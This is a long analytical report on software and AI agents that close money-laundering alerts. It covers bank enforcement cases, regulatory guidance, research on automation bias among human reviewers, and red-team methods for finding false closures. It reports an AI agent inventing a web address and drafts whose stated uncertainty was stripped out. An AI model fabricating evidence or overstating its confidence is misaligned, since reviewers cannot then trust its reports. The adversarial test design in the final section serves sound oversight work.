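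Staff discovered the undercounting in late 2020 and knew that it affected earlier reports, but they did not immediately try to find out how many transactions it had hidden. About two months later, after questions from FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, UBS started an internal lookback. Its investigators finished in 2021, and UBS filed no SARs as a result.

FinCEN reviewed some of those investigations and found them shallow. One concerned a Venezuelan financial institution with a UBS account. The main reason for escalating the alert was that nobody knew who had sent certain wires. UBS asked the relevant branch for the sender's identity, but the branch did not reply. The investigator noted the account's heightened risks but never found out who the sender was. Another alert had been escalated mainly because money seemed to be passing straight through a Mexican customer's account,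 and the investigator did no meaningful analysis of whether it was.

The unanswered request to the branch was like a search that returns no results. The sender may have been respectable, but the investigator had learned nothing since the escalation that made this more likely. A reviewer checking these files could have caught the problem by asking whether the investigation had dealt with the reason for the escalation.

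UBS later carried out a broader lookback with an outside consultant, which led to dozens of SARs on hundreds of transactions. The earlier internal lookback had led to none, but it covered transactions hidden by the Excel error, while the later one covered a much wider set of badly monitored wires. Comparing the two results therefore doesn't give an error rate for the internal investigators.

UBS also lost information because of the delay. Mexican authorities issued an arrest warrant for one customer in 2021, and UBS had failed to investigate some of his transactions from shortly before then. By the time they were investigated, too much time had passed for UBS to identify who had sent him one of the wires, so it filed a SAR without that information. A lookback can therefore find less than a prompt review would have.

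### Closures with an explanation attached

UBS's manually produced report was meant for commodities accounts, but it sometimes picked up wires from other kinds of account by accident. Some reviewers closed these alerts without investigation as "generated in error" or outside the report's scope. Closing them would have been reasonable if another system had been monitoring the wires properly, but none was, and UBS took no steps to check.

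A customer FinCEN calls Customer 2 is a subtler case. He was a professor in the United States when he opened his account in 2008, and UBS rated him low-risk. In 2013 he moved to Russia and joined a technical university backed by the Russian government. Between 2014 and 2022 he received more than $2 million from an account in his own name at a Russian branch of an American institution. Two of the transfers set off alerts because of their link to a high-risk country. UBS closed both alerts without further investigation, because public reports of his university job seemed to explain the transfers.

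The explanation was true, but it contradicted the customer file, which still described a professor living in America. The reviewer had learned that a low-risk customer was working in Russia for a state-backed institution. That was a reason to update the file and reconsider the rating, but the reviewer closed the alert because of it. UBS did not file a SAR on his Russia-related activity until July 2022.

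Until April 2019, UBS also rated certain dollar wires as moderate risk if its systems could not recognise the destination country. A wire to a country known to be high-risk would have been rated high, so a sender could lower the rating by leaving the country unclear. In a periodic review of one Russian oligarch's accounts, UBS read only the first 25 of more than 150 news articles returned by a search. The agents in *WorkBench Revisited* made a similar mistake when they treated five search results as the complete list, but UBS's staff could see how many articles remained.

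### Why UBS's checks found nothing

The new automated system had different faults. UBS connected it to a partial feed of foreign-currency wires instead of the complete feed available at the end of each day. When UBS examined one month's data in early 2022, it found that more than 5% of the wires had never reached the system. About another 12% arrived missing some information about the other party. Staff in payment operations had also changed the label on certain wires from "FX RECEIVED" to "FX RCVD", which kept those wires out of the monitoring system.

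None of UBS's monthly reports on the monitoring model's performance identified a problem. A model can perform well on the wires it receives even if others never reach it. FinCEN found that the failure occurred because no group at UBS was responsible for following the data from its source to the monitoring system. Comparing the number of wires in the payment records with the number in the monitoring system would probably have exposed the gap. So would an exception queue, which collects transactions that a system could not process. UBS did not add one until December 2022.

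In 2020, UBS's internal audit group reported that the firm had adequate temporary controls in place while it waited for the new system, but FinCEN found that it did not. The temporary control for commodities accounts was the handmade Excel report. Staff described it as incomplete and messy, and they ran it only twice to cover nearly all of 2019.

### U.S. Bank: a test that worked, until the bank stopped it

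U.S. Bank, one of the largest American banks, missed suspicious activity because it limited how many alerts it reviewed. From at least 2009 until 2014, it set its monitoring software to produce a fixed number of alerts each month. It also capped the number of alerts from the six rules that generated the most. Under such a cap, the garden centre's cash deposits could go uninvestigated because too many other customers made odd deposits that month.

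Unlike the other two firms, U.S. Bank had a check that worked, called below-threshold testing, in which investigators reviewed samples of activity just under the limits. In November 2011, its staff concluded that an average of 50% of the transactions they had reviewed in the past year had led to a SAR, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). Since most alerts are false alarms, the bank was ignoring activity that was far more likely to be suspicious than a typical bank's alerts.

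The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 instead of raising the limits, which was the obvious response and the one some employees wanted. In 2009, the bank's own anti-money-laundering officer had warned the chief compliance officer that a regulator could easily use the tests to argue for higher limits.

The bank capped the number of alerts because investigating more would have meant hiring more people. In 2012 it had over $340 billion in assets and 30 investigators. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts investigated was increasingly "based solely on staffing levels", and the anti-money-laundering officer wrote that the staff were stretched dangerously thin. The OCC had warned the bank several times against fitting its monitoring to the size of its staff, and the bank took steps to avoid telling the OCC about the caps. In 2013 employees drafted a presentation for the chief executive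 that mentioned the caps, and the chief compliance officer removed the references.

Under another rule, if an account had set off an alert in the past 90 days, the main monitoring rules would not raise another, however suspicious the new activity looked and even if the earlier alert had led to a SAR. One wrong closure could therefore lead to several missed alerts. Suppose the garden centre's first alert came in mid-April and an analyst wrongly put it down to a busy spring and closed it. The owner could then have deposited cash in any pattern until mid-July without setting off those rules. A review of just three monitoring rules in 2013 estimated that the 90-day rule had suppressed about 6,888 productive alerts.

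Some alerts got no attention. A review of wire transfers in June 2013 found that more than 57,000 customers had set off alerts (some perhaps counted twice) and that the bank had reviewed fewer than 100 of them. These alerts weren't closed in the strict sense, because nobody made a decision about them, but the result for the authorities was the same.

The OCC had recommended independent validation of the monitoring software since 2008, and that validation should have included a challenge to the settings. Instead, U.S. Bank had the manager who ran the software write the validation, and a colleague read it and signed to confirm that it made sense. The manager assured the colleague that by signing he wasn't claiming to have validated anything. He also wrote that a proper outside review would cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and that the colleague was "sufficient" until the bank was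 "forced to go there".

In about 2014, an outside consultant sampled 68 accounts that the monitoring rules had flagged in 2013 but which fell below the alert limits. The consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity in 26 of the accounts (38%). The bank then ran lookbacks that produced more than 24,000 new alerts and led it to file 2,121 late SARs, covering more than $700 million. The suppressed alerts accounted for 1,528 of those SARs.

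That is fewer than 9 SARs for every 100 lookback alerts, well below the 50% in the bank's own tests. The 50% can't be applied to everything the bank ignored, because the lookbacks also covered other failings and the tests had sampled only activity just below the limits, where suspicious cases are likely to be most common. But the lookbacks covered only six-month periods, and FinCEN concluded that a complete lookback would have found many more missing reports.

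FinCEN set U.S. Bank's penalty at $185 million, as part of a wider settlement in which the bank's parent company agreed to forfeit $528 million. For a civil penalty of this kind, FinCEN needs to show only reckless disregard or willful blindness, not intent to break the law. U.S. Bank would have had more difficulty pleading ignorance than a bank that runs no tests might, because it had written test results and chose to stop collecting them.

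### The law applies whoever closes the alert

American law treats an alert closed by software the same as one closed by an analyst. Banks must have a compliance programme with internal controls, independent testing, a responsible officer and staff training. They must also file a suspicious activity report (SAR) on a transaction of $5,000 or more if they know, suspect or have reason to suspect, for example, that it has no apparent lawful purpose and they know of no reasonable explanation for it "after examining the available facts".

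Those last words apply when an alert is closed because a search found nothing. If the garden centre's old statements are in the archive, they are available facts, and a bank whose agent searched under the wrong customer number has not examined them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026) explains that using AI changes neither a bank's obligations nor the standard for a violation, so errors in closing alerts can still breach the Bank Secrecy Act.

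The OCC ordered Community Federal to handle alerts effectively and on time, taking proper account of what it knows about the customer. The bank must also find and correct missing or inaccurate customer information. The OCC did not forbid the bank to auto-close alerts, and a bank could meet these terms with software, analysts or both.

In 2026, American regulators proposed a new version of the rules on compliance programmes that would give FinCEN a larger role in supervision and enforcement. The Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) invited comments until June 9.

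### Guidance on models, and what it leaves out

Guidance on model risk gives more detailed advice on testing software. Model risk is the risk that a bank makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or misused. In April 2026, the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on how model risk guidance applied to anti-money-laundering systems.

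In SR 26-2, the agencies say banks should generally validate a model before its first use, keep monitoring it afterwards, and compare its outputs with actual outcomes. They also recommend "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough standing to get things changed. The colleague who signed U.S. Bank's validation would not have met that standard.

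A bank would need to reopen a sample of the alerts a model closed to compare the model's outputs with real outcomes. This is an inference from the general principle, not an instruction from the agencies.

The guidance covers only part of the alert process. It defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This leaves out simple arithmetic in spreadsheets, so the guidance has no advice on checking whether a spreadsheet like UBS's adds up wires correctly. It also leaves out software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind them, such as a rule to close every alert under $5,000. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI on the grounds that they are new and changing quickly.

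A statistical model that scores alerts and closes those with low scores is therefore covered, but an agent built on a language model, like those at OnePay and Amalgamated Bank, is not, even if it closes the same alerts. The agencies tell banks to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for excluded tools.

SR 26-2 is not binding, even for the software it covers. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticise a bank merely for ignoring it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

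When the new guidance came out, the OCC (2026) announced that the three agencies would soon formally request comments on how banks use AI, including AI agents. The request would not create duties, and in June it was still only planned, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) has made a separate request about how it examines banks' information technology, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

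### What examiners now look for in AI systems

By June, without waiting for the comments, examiners were asking banks during routine examinations how they used AI for tasks such as customer identity checks and sanctions screening, CNA reported. By October, their questions had turned to AI agents. Reuters' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) describes regulators asking whether people remain involved in key decisions, whether banks can trace and audit what an agent decided, and how they would shut one down.

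On November 4, 2026, the OCC gave its examiners a framework for reviewing generative and agentic AI, which SR 26-2 had left out. The framework sorts uses of AI into four tiers by the harm they could do. Its examples put AML alert handling in Tier 2, or high risk, while an agent that makes payments by itself is in Tier 1 and a tool that summarises internal documents for credit decisions is in Tier 3.

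The tiers depend partly on how people oversee the system. Crowell & Moring explain that with a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves each output before the bank acts on it. With a "human on the loop", a person watches the system and can step in. The typical Tier 2 system has a human on the loop. Tier 3 covers decision-support tools that always have a human in the loop and make only limited use of sensitive data.

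Having an analyst confirm every decision may not be enough to place a bank's recommended-closure system in Tier 3, because reviewing an alert involves a lot of sensitive customer data and the analyst's confirmation has to be a real review. The OCC warns against reducing the human role to "a nominal click".

It is less clear what makes a review more than a click. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) reports that examiners should consider whether reviewers have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. An analyst who sees only the agent's summary may lack the information. An analyst with two minutes for each alert may lack the practical ability, even if the bank's procedures give them the authority to reject a closure.

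Steptoe also report that testing a system once may not be enough if its answers vary from run to run, or if its behaviour changes when somebody updates the model or edits its instructions. A bank could validate an agent in March and find in June that the supplier's new model closes more alerts. Another account, the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, adds that banks should consider keeping records detailed enough to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions, and having procedures to suspend the system or reverse harmful actions. For a closed alert, reversal means reopening it, and the record would need to include every search, including those that found nothing.

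None of this creates new requirements. The OCC wrote the framework for examiners and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. Departing from it is not in itself a violation.

Examiners also have less room than before to criticise a weakness early. Their main formal tool is the "matter requiring attention", a written demand that a bank fix a problem. Under OCC and FDIC standards that took effect on November 2, 2026, examiners can issue one only for an actual violation of banking or related law, or for an imprudent practice that meets the agencies' criteria for material financial risk. Crowell & Moring point out that a possible future legal violation is not enough by itself.

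This could matter a great deal for software that closes alerts. Suppose an examiner finds that a bank's analysts confirm every closure the agent recommends, usually within seconds, and that nobody has reopened any of the alerts. The examiner can raise the concern, but to show a reporting violation, someone would have to find suspicious activity that the bank should have reported, and the evidence would be in the closed alerts. Approval records would show that a person confirmed each closure, but not whether that person would have noticed a wrong one.

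## Why do human reviewers let false closures stand?

Security analysts miss many more attacks when an AI agent has already cleared them. In a Microsoft trial of an agent the company sells, analysts who could see the agent's verdicts missed 46% of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, compared with 17% for analysts working without it (Bono, 2025, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*).

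Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for money laundering. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* found evidence from reviewers or users in only 3 of 18 sources on fraud and investigation. The experiments below come mostly from security, medicine and visual search, so they are more useful for understanding how a bank's reviewers could go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

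### Following advice and trusting silence

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation, or the lack of a warning from it, instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the machine did not flag. A reviewer can make both on the same alert. An analyst who agrees when software wrongly recommends closing the garden centre's alert makes an error of commission. If the analyst also never looks at the sister's account because the software did not mention it, that is an error of omission. Under auto-closure only errors of omission are possible, because nobody receives a recommendation.

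Bono's trial mainly tests the first. He gave 167 outside security analysts 25 emails each, all of which Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing. One group worked unaided, another saw the agent's verdict and a short explanation for each email, and a third had the emails in the agent's order without its verdicts. The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono introduced some. To create a wrongly cleared email, he changed the verdict on a malicious one and attached an explanation written for a harmless email of the same kind. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 came with the explanation for a genuine Microsoft 365 message.

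| Email | Share of analysts who called it malicious, with the agent | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, and the agent flagged it | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, but the agent cleared it | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless, but the agent flagged it | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, and the agent cleared it | 14% | 35% |

When the agent flagged an email, its verdict made little difference to analysts' judgments, and the six-point gaps could be chance. When it cleared an email, analysts became much less suspicious. Their false alarms on harmless emails fell from 35% to 14%, but they also missed more malicious emails.

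Each analyst saw only one wrongly cleared email, so the 46% is based on 56 decisions. The invented mistakes may also have been easier to spot than real ones, because an agent is more likely to wrongly clear an email that looks harmless to people.

Evidence that people trust an automated system when it raises no alert comes from older software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that users in aviation and monitoring tasks overlooked problems that an automated system failed to flag. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes the same problem with programs that mark suspicious areas on mammograms. These programs help when they are accurate, but people miss more cancers when they fail.

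Wrong advice can have a much larger effect than in Bono's trial. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers.

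Other studies report much lower figures. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a sample, then saw an AI's estimate. In 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches (7% of all assessments) turned a right answer into a wrong one. The 560 assessments include those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone, so the 7% isn't comparable with Bono's 46%.

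*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found the opposite of automation bias. Second readers checked a first opinion from either a person or an AI. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if the AI had given that opinion. But the AI raised more false alarms than human first readers, so many of the opinions that second readers overturned may have been false alarms. Overall accuracy was also lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%).

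Results also depend on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. Experts doing something close to their own job showed a much weaker effect or none. Bono's participants were professionals doing a realistic version of their job, which makes his result harder to dismiss, though all they had at stake was a payment of up to $85.

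### Why rare mistakes are hard to see

In the earlier example, 1 in 200 of the bank's closures was wrong. If better software reduced that to 100 of the 80,000 closures, a reviewer confirming the closures would see 799 correct ones for every wrong one.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and study it by showing people a series of images and changing only how often the target appears. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people missed targets four times as often when 1% of bags contained one as when 50% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, report that lowering prevalence alone can raise miss rates from 10% to between 30% and 40%. Among untrained people, the miss rate can pass 40% when targets appear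 in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out why people miss rare targets. They separated how well people can tell a target from a non-target (sensitivity) from how much evidence they want before they say a target is there (the criterion). Sensitivity did not reliably change when targets became rare. The criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering "absent", a very large effect, meaning that people needed more evidence before they reported a target.

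They also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people searching X-ray images of baggage looked at fewer objects per bag when targets were rare. An analyst might likewise open fewer records before agreeing that an alert is harmless.

Training does not seem to eliminate the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and airport security officers, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. But the effect failed to replicate in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, where even novices did not miss lesions more often when they were rare, perhaps because the task was easy. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average of 1.8 is probably too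 high.

Feedback raises a bigger doubt about applying this to banks. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right. In some classification tasks without feedback, people instead counted more borderline cases as targets when targets became rare. AML analysts rarely learn that a closure was wrong, which might protect them from the shift. They may well learn that an escalation was a false alarm, though, and hearing only about those errors could push them towards closing cases. None of these experiments tested such one-sided feedback or asked people to read a case file instead of searching an image.

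### What a case summary hides

A reviewer who reads a summary before the evidence starts with an explanation to check. Suppose the agent's summary for the garden centre describes a seasonal cash business with no previous alerts and deposits that fit spring trade. A careful analyst might confirm that the business sells plants and that plants sell in spring. But nothing in the summary gives the analyst a reason to look for the old structuring alerts under the owner's previous customer number.

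Links to source records, like those in the FIS product, let an analyst confirm that a statement matches a record, but there is no link to a record that the agent never retrieved.

A summary can make missing information seem reassuring. In a sample explanation for a harmless email, Microsoft's agent reports that the sender had not written before and that the reputation of the sender's domain was unknown. It then dismisses both points because all the other evidence suggested the email was harmless. That was correct for this email, but a reviewer who reads such explanations all day will see unknowns dismissed many times, nearly always correctly.

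A coherent explanation is also a poor sign that a decision is right. In *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), an agent investigated 60 cases that a statistical model had already scored. The model's scores alone were right in 43 cases, and the agent was right in 39. The agent often wrote a coherent explanation even when it changed a right answer into a wrong one, so a person reading only the explanations would have had trouble telling which changes were mistakes.

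In *Co-Investigator AI* (2025), six AML investigators at a financial technology company rated AI-written drafts of suspicious activity reports 70% complete on average. We can learn little from these ratings about omissions in closed cases, because someone had already decided that the cases were suspicious. When a summary recommends closure, the reviewer has less reason to ask what it leaves out. No experiment here compares reviewers who read a summary first with reviewers who start from the records, so we don't know how much this affects closures.

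### Closing is the easier choice

Confirming a closure takes a click, while escalating it starts an investigation and usually requires a written reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions on a labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably.

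Deferring to the machine can even be the sensible choice for the reviewer. Bono's analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one point for identifying a harmless one, and he ranked them on speed as well as points. He also told the group with the agent that about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. At that rate, 50 of every 1,000 emails the agent cleared would be malicious. Based on the results of the group without the agent, an analyst who relied on their own judgment would catch about 42 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 333 harmless ones. Compared with agreeing with the agent every time, the analyst would gain about 166 points from the catches and lose about 333 from the false alarms. Agreeing every time would therefore score higher, and it is also faster.

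For independent judgment to break even, each catch would have to be worth about eight points. If only 1 in 200 closures were wrong and the analyst were equally accurate, each catch would have to be worth about 84 points. Real analysts can do better by flagging only the cases that worry them most, but the arithmetic shows that rarer errors require a larger reward for each catch. A bank that measures its reviewers by alerts cleared per hour doesn't reward them for catches.

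Reviewers are also more likely to be penalised for a needless escalation than for a false closure. The escalation soon reaches a colleague, who may complain, while the closure is discovered only if someone reopens the alert. Rewards can help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, rewarding some targets more than others helped people find rare ones, but rarity had the stronger effect when the two conflicted.

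The evidence on time pressure is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one at a rate of about 7% with or without time pressure, but their errors in those cases were larger under pressure. A bank that allows two minutes per alert would also give reviewers less time to look at the records, which is a different kind of pressure from being told to hurry.

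### Do explanations, confidence scores or training help?

Explanations help if they make the answer easy to check. *Trusting the Tool* summarises earlier experiments in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's output was much easier than doing the task alone, and others in which they increased it. An analyst can easily check a statement that a customer received $40,000 from a particular company, but checking that a customer has no links to other customers means repeating the search or thinking of a better one. Explanations are therefore likely to help least with claims that something is absent, which support many closures.

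Confidence signals have done better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, half of it deliberately wrong. Some physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. They scored an average of 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9 points. The three models could check the advice against the written case. But if they rated a closure using a case file that lacked the old structuring alerts, all three might still rate it as sound.

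Training in how language models work does not remove the problem. All 44 physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Physicians who received sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning. Those who received suggestions with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. If the second group did as well as the first on the three cases with sound suggestions, it scored about 62% on the other three.

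The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. Job experience may help more. It reduced the damage in the mammogram experiment. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that more highly trained radiology residents had about a tenth the odds of automation bias that less trained residents had, but the study was too small to be conclusive.

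Warnings about specific failures are also promising. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people about the downsides of relying on a detection program made them depend on it less, while they still benefited from it. By contrast, Bono told his analysts that the agent's clearances were right 95% of the time, which was accurate but may have sounded more like a recommendation than a warning.

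### Seven tickets in a security centre

None of the language-model experiments above involved live cases. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) studied analysts handling real alerts at a university's security operations centre, staffed mostly by students. They built the Companion, an agent that investigates an alert and drafts a report for the analyst to edit and file. They then compared its drafts with the final reports on 108 tickets from six of the more experienced analysts.

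On seven tickets, the Companion drafted "malicious" and the analyst closed the case as benign. One of those drafts was clearly wrong. The alert linked to a page about a known piece of malware as background, and the Companion reported the malware as though it had been found on the computer.

Banstola and colleagues consider the other six to be judgment calls. Five depended on how much weight to give an internet address's clean reputation when a detection rule had matched something hostile. In four of these, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, which came from servers at large cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. The Companion still classified the traffic as malicious, while the analysts closed the tickets because the firewall had stopped it.

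Both verdicts could be right, because hostile traffic may need no further action once a firewall has blocked it. But a failed attack is not benign, and the sender may try again. A clean reputation is also weak evidence that a server is safe, since anyone could have rented it that morning. An AML analyst could make the same mistake with a payment the bank refused. Closing the alert seems harmless because no money moved, but the customer's reason for attempting the payment may still need investigating.

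The seven tickets are part of a wider pattern. The analysts lowered the Companion's verdict on 34 tickets and raised it on two. They also deleted its recommended action on 34 tickets, though not exactly the same 34, and never added an action it had not recommended. The published counts imply that they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts.

Many of these decisions were probably right. Of the 40 drafts marked "uncertain", analysts closed 26 as benign, and 15 of those involved the same kind of encrypted tunnel, which students often set up on their own devices. The analysts had this background knowledge, which the Companion lacked. But an analyst could mistake an intruder's tunnel for a student's, just as a reviewer could attribute structuring at a garden centre to a busy season. Nobody independently reinvestigated the tickets, so the number of false closures is unknown.

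Banstola and colleagues conclude that their analysts did not simply trust the Companion, and they have some good evidence. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address in a draft had come from and discovered that the Companion had made it up. But in nearly all the disagreements, the analyst considered the case less serious than the Companion had rated it. The study therefore offers little evidence that analysts would resist a wrong recommendation to close a case.

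The analysts used the Companion on only three tickets in its first four weeks, and were persuaded to use its drafts much more once it attached screenshots of its lookups. A screenshot proves that the Companion did not invent a result, but not that it looked in the right place. On 26 tickets, analysts also deleted the Companion's statements of uncertainty, so later reviewers of the final report would see a more confident conclusion than the investigation had reached.

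### Does human review give false assurance?

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people often cannot provide the oversight such policies require, and that the policies then make flawed systems seem safer than they are. A bank could make this mistake by treating an analyst's approval of every closure as proof that its software is under control.

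Security practitioners in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) ranked over-reliance on language models as a greater concern than the models' tendency to make things up. Yet they largely wanted to keep a person involved, and only a minority would let a model decide by itself.

Based on his trial, Bono instead recommends that analysts stop reviewing emails the agent has cleared, because they will probably agree with the agent anyway. This amounts to auto-closure, and it would save a lot of time, since the agent cleared 20 of the 25 emails in each queue.

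But his own figures suggest that the review had some value. Suppose the agent flags 80% of malicious emails, as it did in the test queues. If analysts review only the flagged emails, they confirm 88% of the malicious ones and so catch about 70% of all malicious emails. If they also review the cleared emails, they catch 54% of the malicious ones the agent missed, and the total rises to about 81%. For each extra attack caught, they read about 37 cleared emails and wrongly flag five harmless ones. At a bank where 1 in 200 closures is wrong, a reviewer with the same catch rate would read about 370 closures to find one wrong closure, and the catch rate would probably be lower because wrong closures are so rare.

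Alert review is imperfect with or without people. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (2026), human advisers withheld warnings in 16% to 26% of high-risk investment cases when an investor kept pressing them, while AI models almost never did. Human review has to add something that the software lacks.

One way to catch more false closures is to have reviewers examine a case before they see the machine's answer. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) found that people missed fewer cancers when they searched a mammogram before seeing the program's marks, with no increase in false alarms. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also reports that combining independent human and AI judgments improves accuracy. Neither approach would help much if the reviewer and the software worked from the same incomplete file.

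People can also find evidence that the software cannot. On 12 of the 108 tickets in the university study, the Companion's tools returned nothing, and the analyst supplied the missing details about a device, its user or the traffic by hand.

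## How do red-team tests reveal false closures?

A red-team test gives a system cases designed to make it fail and records how often it fails. To look for false closures, a firm takes cases it knows are suspicious, hides part of the evidence or makes it unclear, and counts how often the software closes them. This is a lot of work, and a firm might reasonably ask why its existing accuracy figures aren't enough.

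### Why ordinary accuracy tests miss the problem

An ordinary accuracy test compares the software's decisions with a bank's past ones, so it marks the software correct when it repeats an analyst's wrong closure, as in the earlier example of seasonal businesses. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on security alerts, describes systems that learn from analysts' past decisions, including AACT, which imitates analysts to close harmless alerts automatically. Such systems have low reported false-negative rates. But if the test also treats the analysts' decisions as correct, a low rate means only that the software rarely closes alerts the analysts escalated.

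Better labels would still leave too few suspicious cases. Suppose a bank had its best investigators re-examine 1,000 random alerts. At the 2% rate in the earlier example, about 20 would be suspicious. If the software had closed four of them, its false closure rate would appear to be 20%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. If searches wrongly come back empty on 3% of alerts, this probably happened on none of the 20. The bank would then learn nothing about the effect of empty searches, even though Tsegai and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to dismiss attacks after them.

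Security tests can also include too few attacks to measure a miss rate reliably. One data set in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* contained 30 false alarms and only five attacks. Software that caught all five could still have a true miss rate of over 40%.

A test can leave out dangerous cases altogether. In *Veritas-RPM*, Misro, Sharma and Gowda (2026) tested software meant to spare British clinicians false alarms from patients' home monitors. All 98 of their synthetic test cases were false alarms. The software suppressed 82 and passed 16 to clinical staff, and the researchers counted those 16 as errors. Because the test contained no emergencies, it could not show whether the software would miss one, and a program that suppressed every alert would have scored 98 out of 98.

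Misro and colleagues write that their design prevents a language model's mistaken inference from suppressing a true clinical event. They may be right, but they had no true clinical events to test this on. Their scoring also counts cautious escalation as an error. In seven of the 16 errors, the device had sent a warning too vague to interpret, and the software escalated by default. The researchers sensibly suggest giving the software better information about the device. But telling it to suppress anything unclear would raise the score just as much, and would be dangerous with real patients.

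The success criteria for a planned follow-up on 200 real cases are fewer false escalations, better suppression of false alarms when signals conflict, and speed. None of these measures missed emergencies. A supplier that demonstrates its product on a bank's known false alarms is running the same kind of test.

### Building the test cases

The bank first needs cases where it knows the right answer. Past SARs are the easiest to collect, and they usually come with a full investigation. They record suspicion rather than guilt, which is enough to judge whether an alert deserved escalation. But because the bank caught these cases, they over-represent the patterns it is good at recognising. Frauds that the bank learned about from a victim, the police or another bank are more revealing. The bank can also construct laundering patterns that it has never seen in its own data.

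Constructed cases are more convincing when they sit among real activity. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) built *SIR-Bench*, a test for agents that investigate security incidents in Amazon's cloud, from 129 patterns in real incident records. When the original incident was a false alarm, they rebuilt a similar cloud environment and carried out an attack in it. A bank could similarly add structured deposits to a year of transactions from an ordinary shop. *AMLBench* keeps other transactions around each of its 24 cryptocurrency thefts, so the agent has to pick out the relevant transfers, which make up 0.7% of the records in one case and 90% in another.

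The firm must also restore each file to its state on the day of the alert. An old case file may contain the SAR itself, or a letter closing the account, and the software could read the answer there. In their AML test, Torres and colleagues prevented this by letting the system retrieve past cases only from its training data and by excluding anything written after the decision.

The test also needs harmless cases, because otherwise software that escalates everything would get a perfect score. These work best when they closely resemble the suspicious ones. For example, in a harmless version of the garden centre case, last April's statements would show the same spring rise.

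The firm then makes variants of each case, changing one thing at a time:

- It removes a document, such as last year's statements.
- It blanks a field, such as the customer's expected turnover.
- It makes a search return nothing, or fail with an error.
- It adds an innocent explanation that is plausible but unsupported.
- It splits the activity over several alerts.

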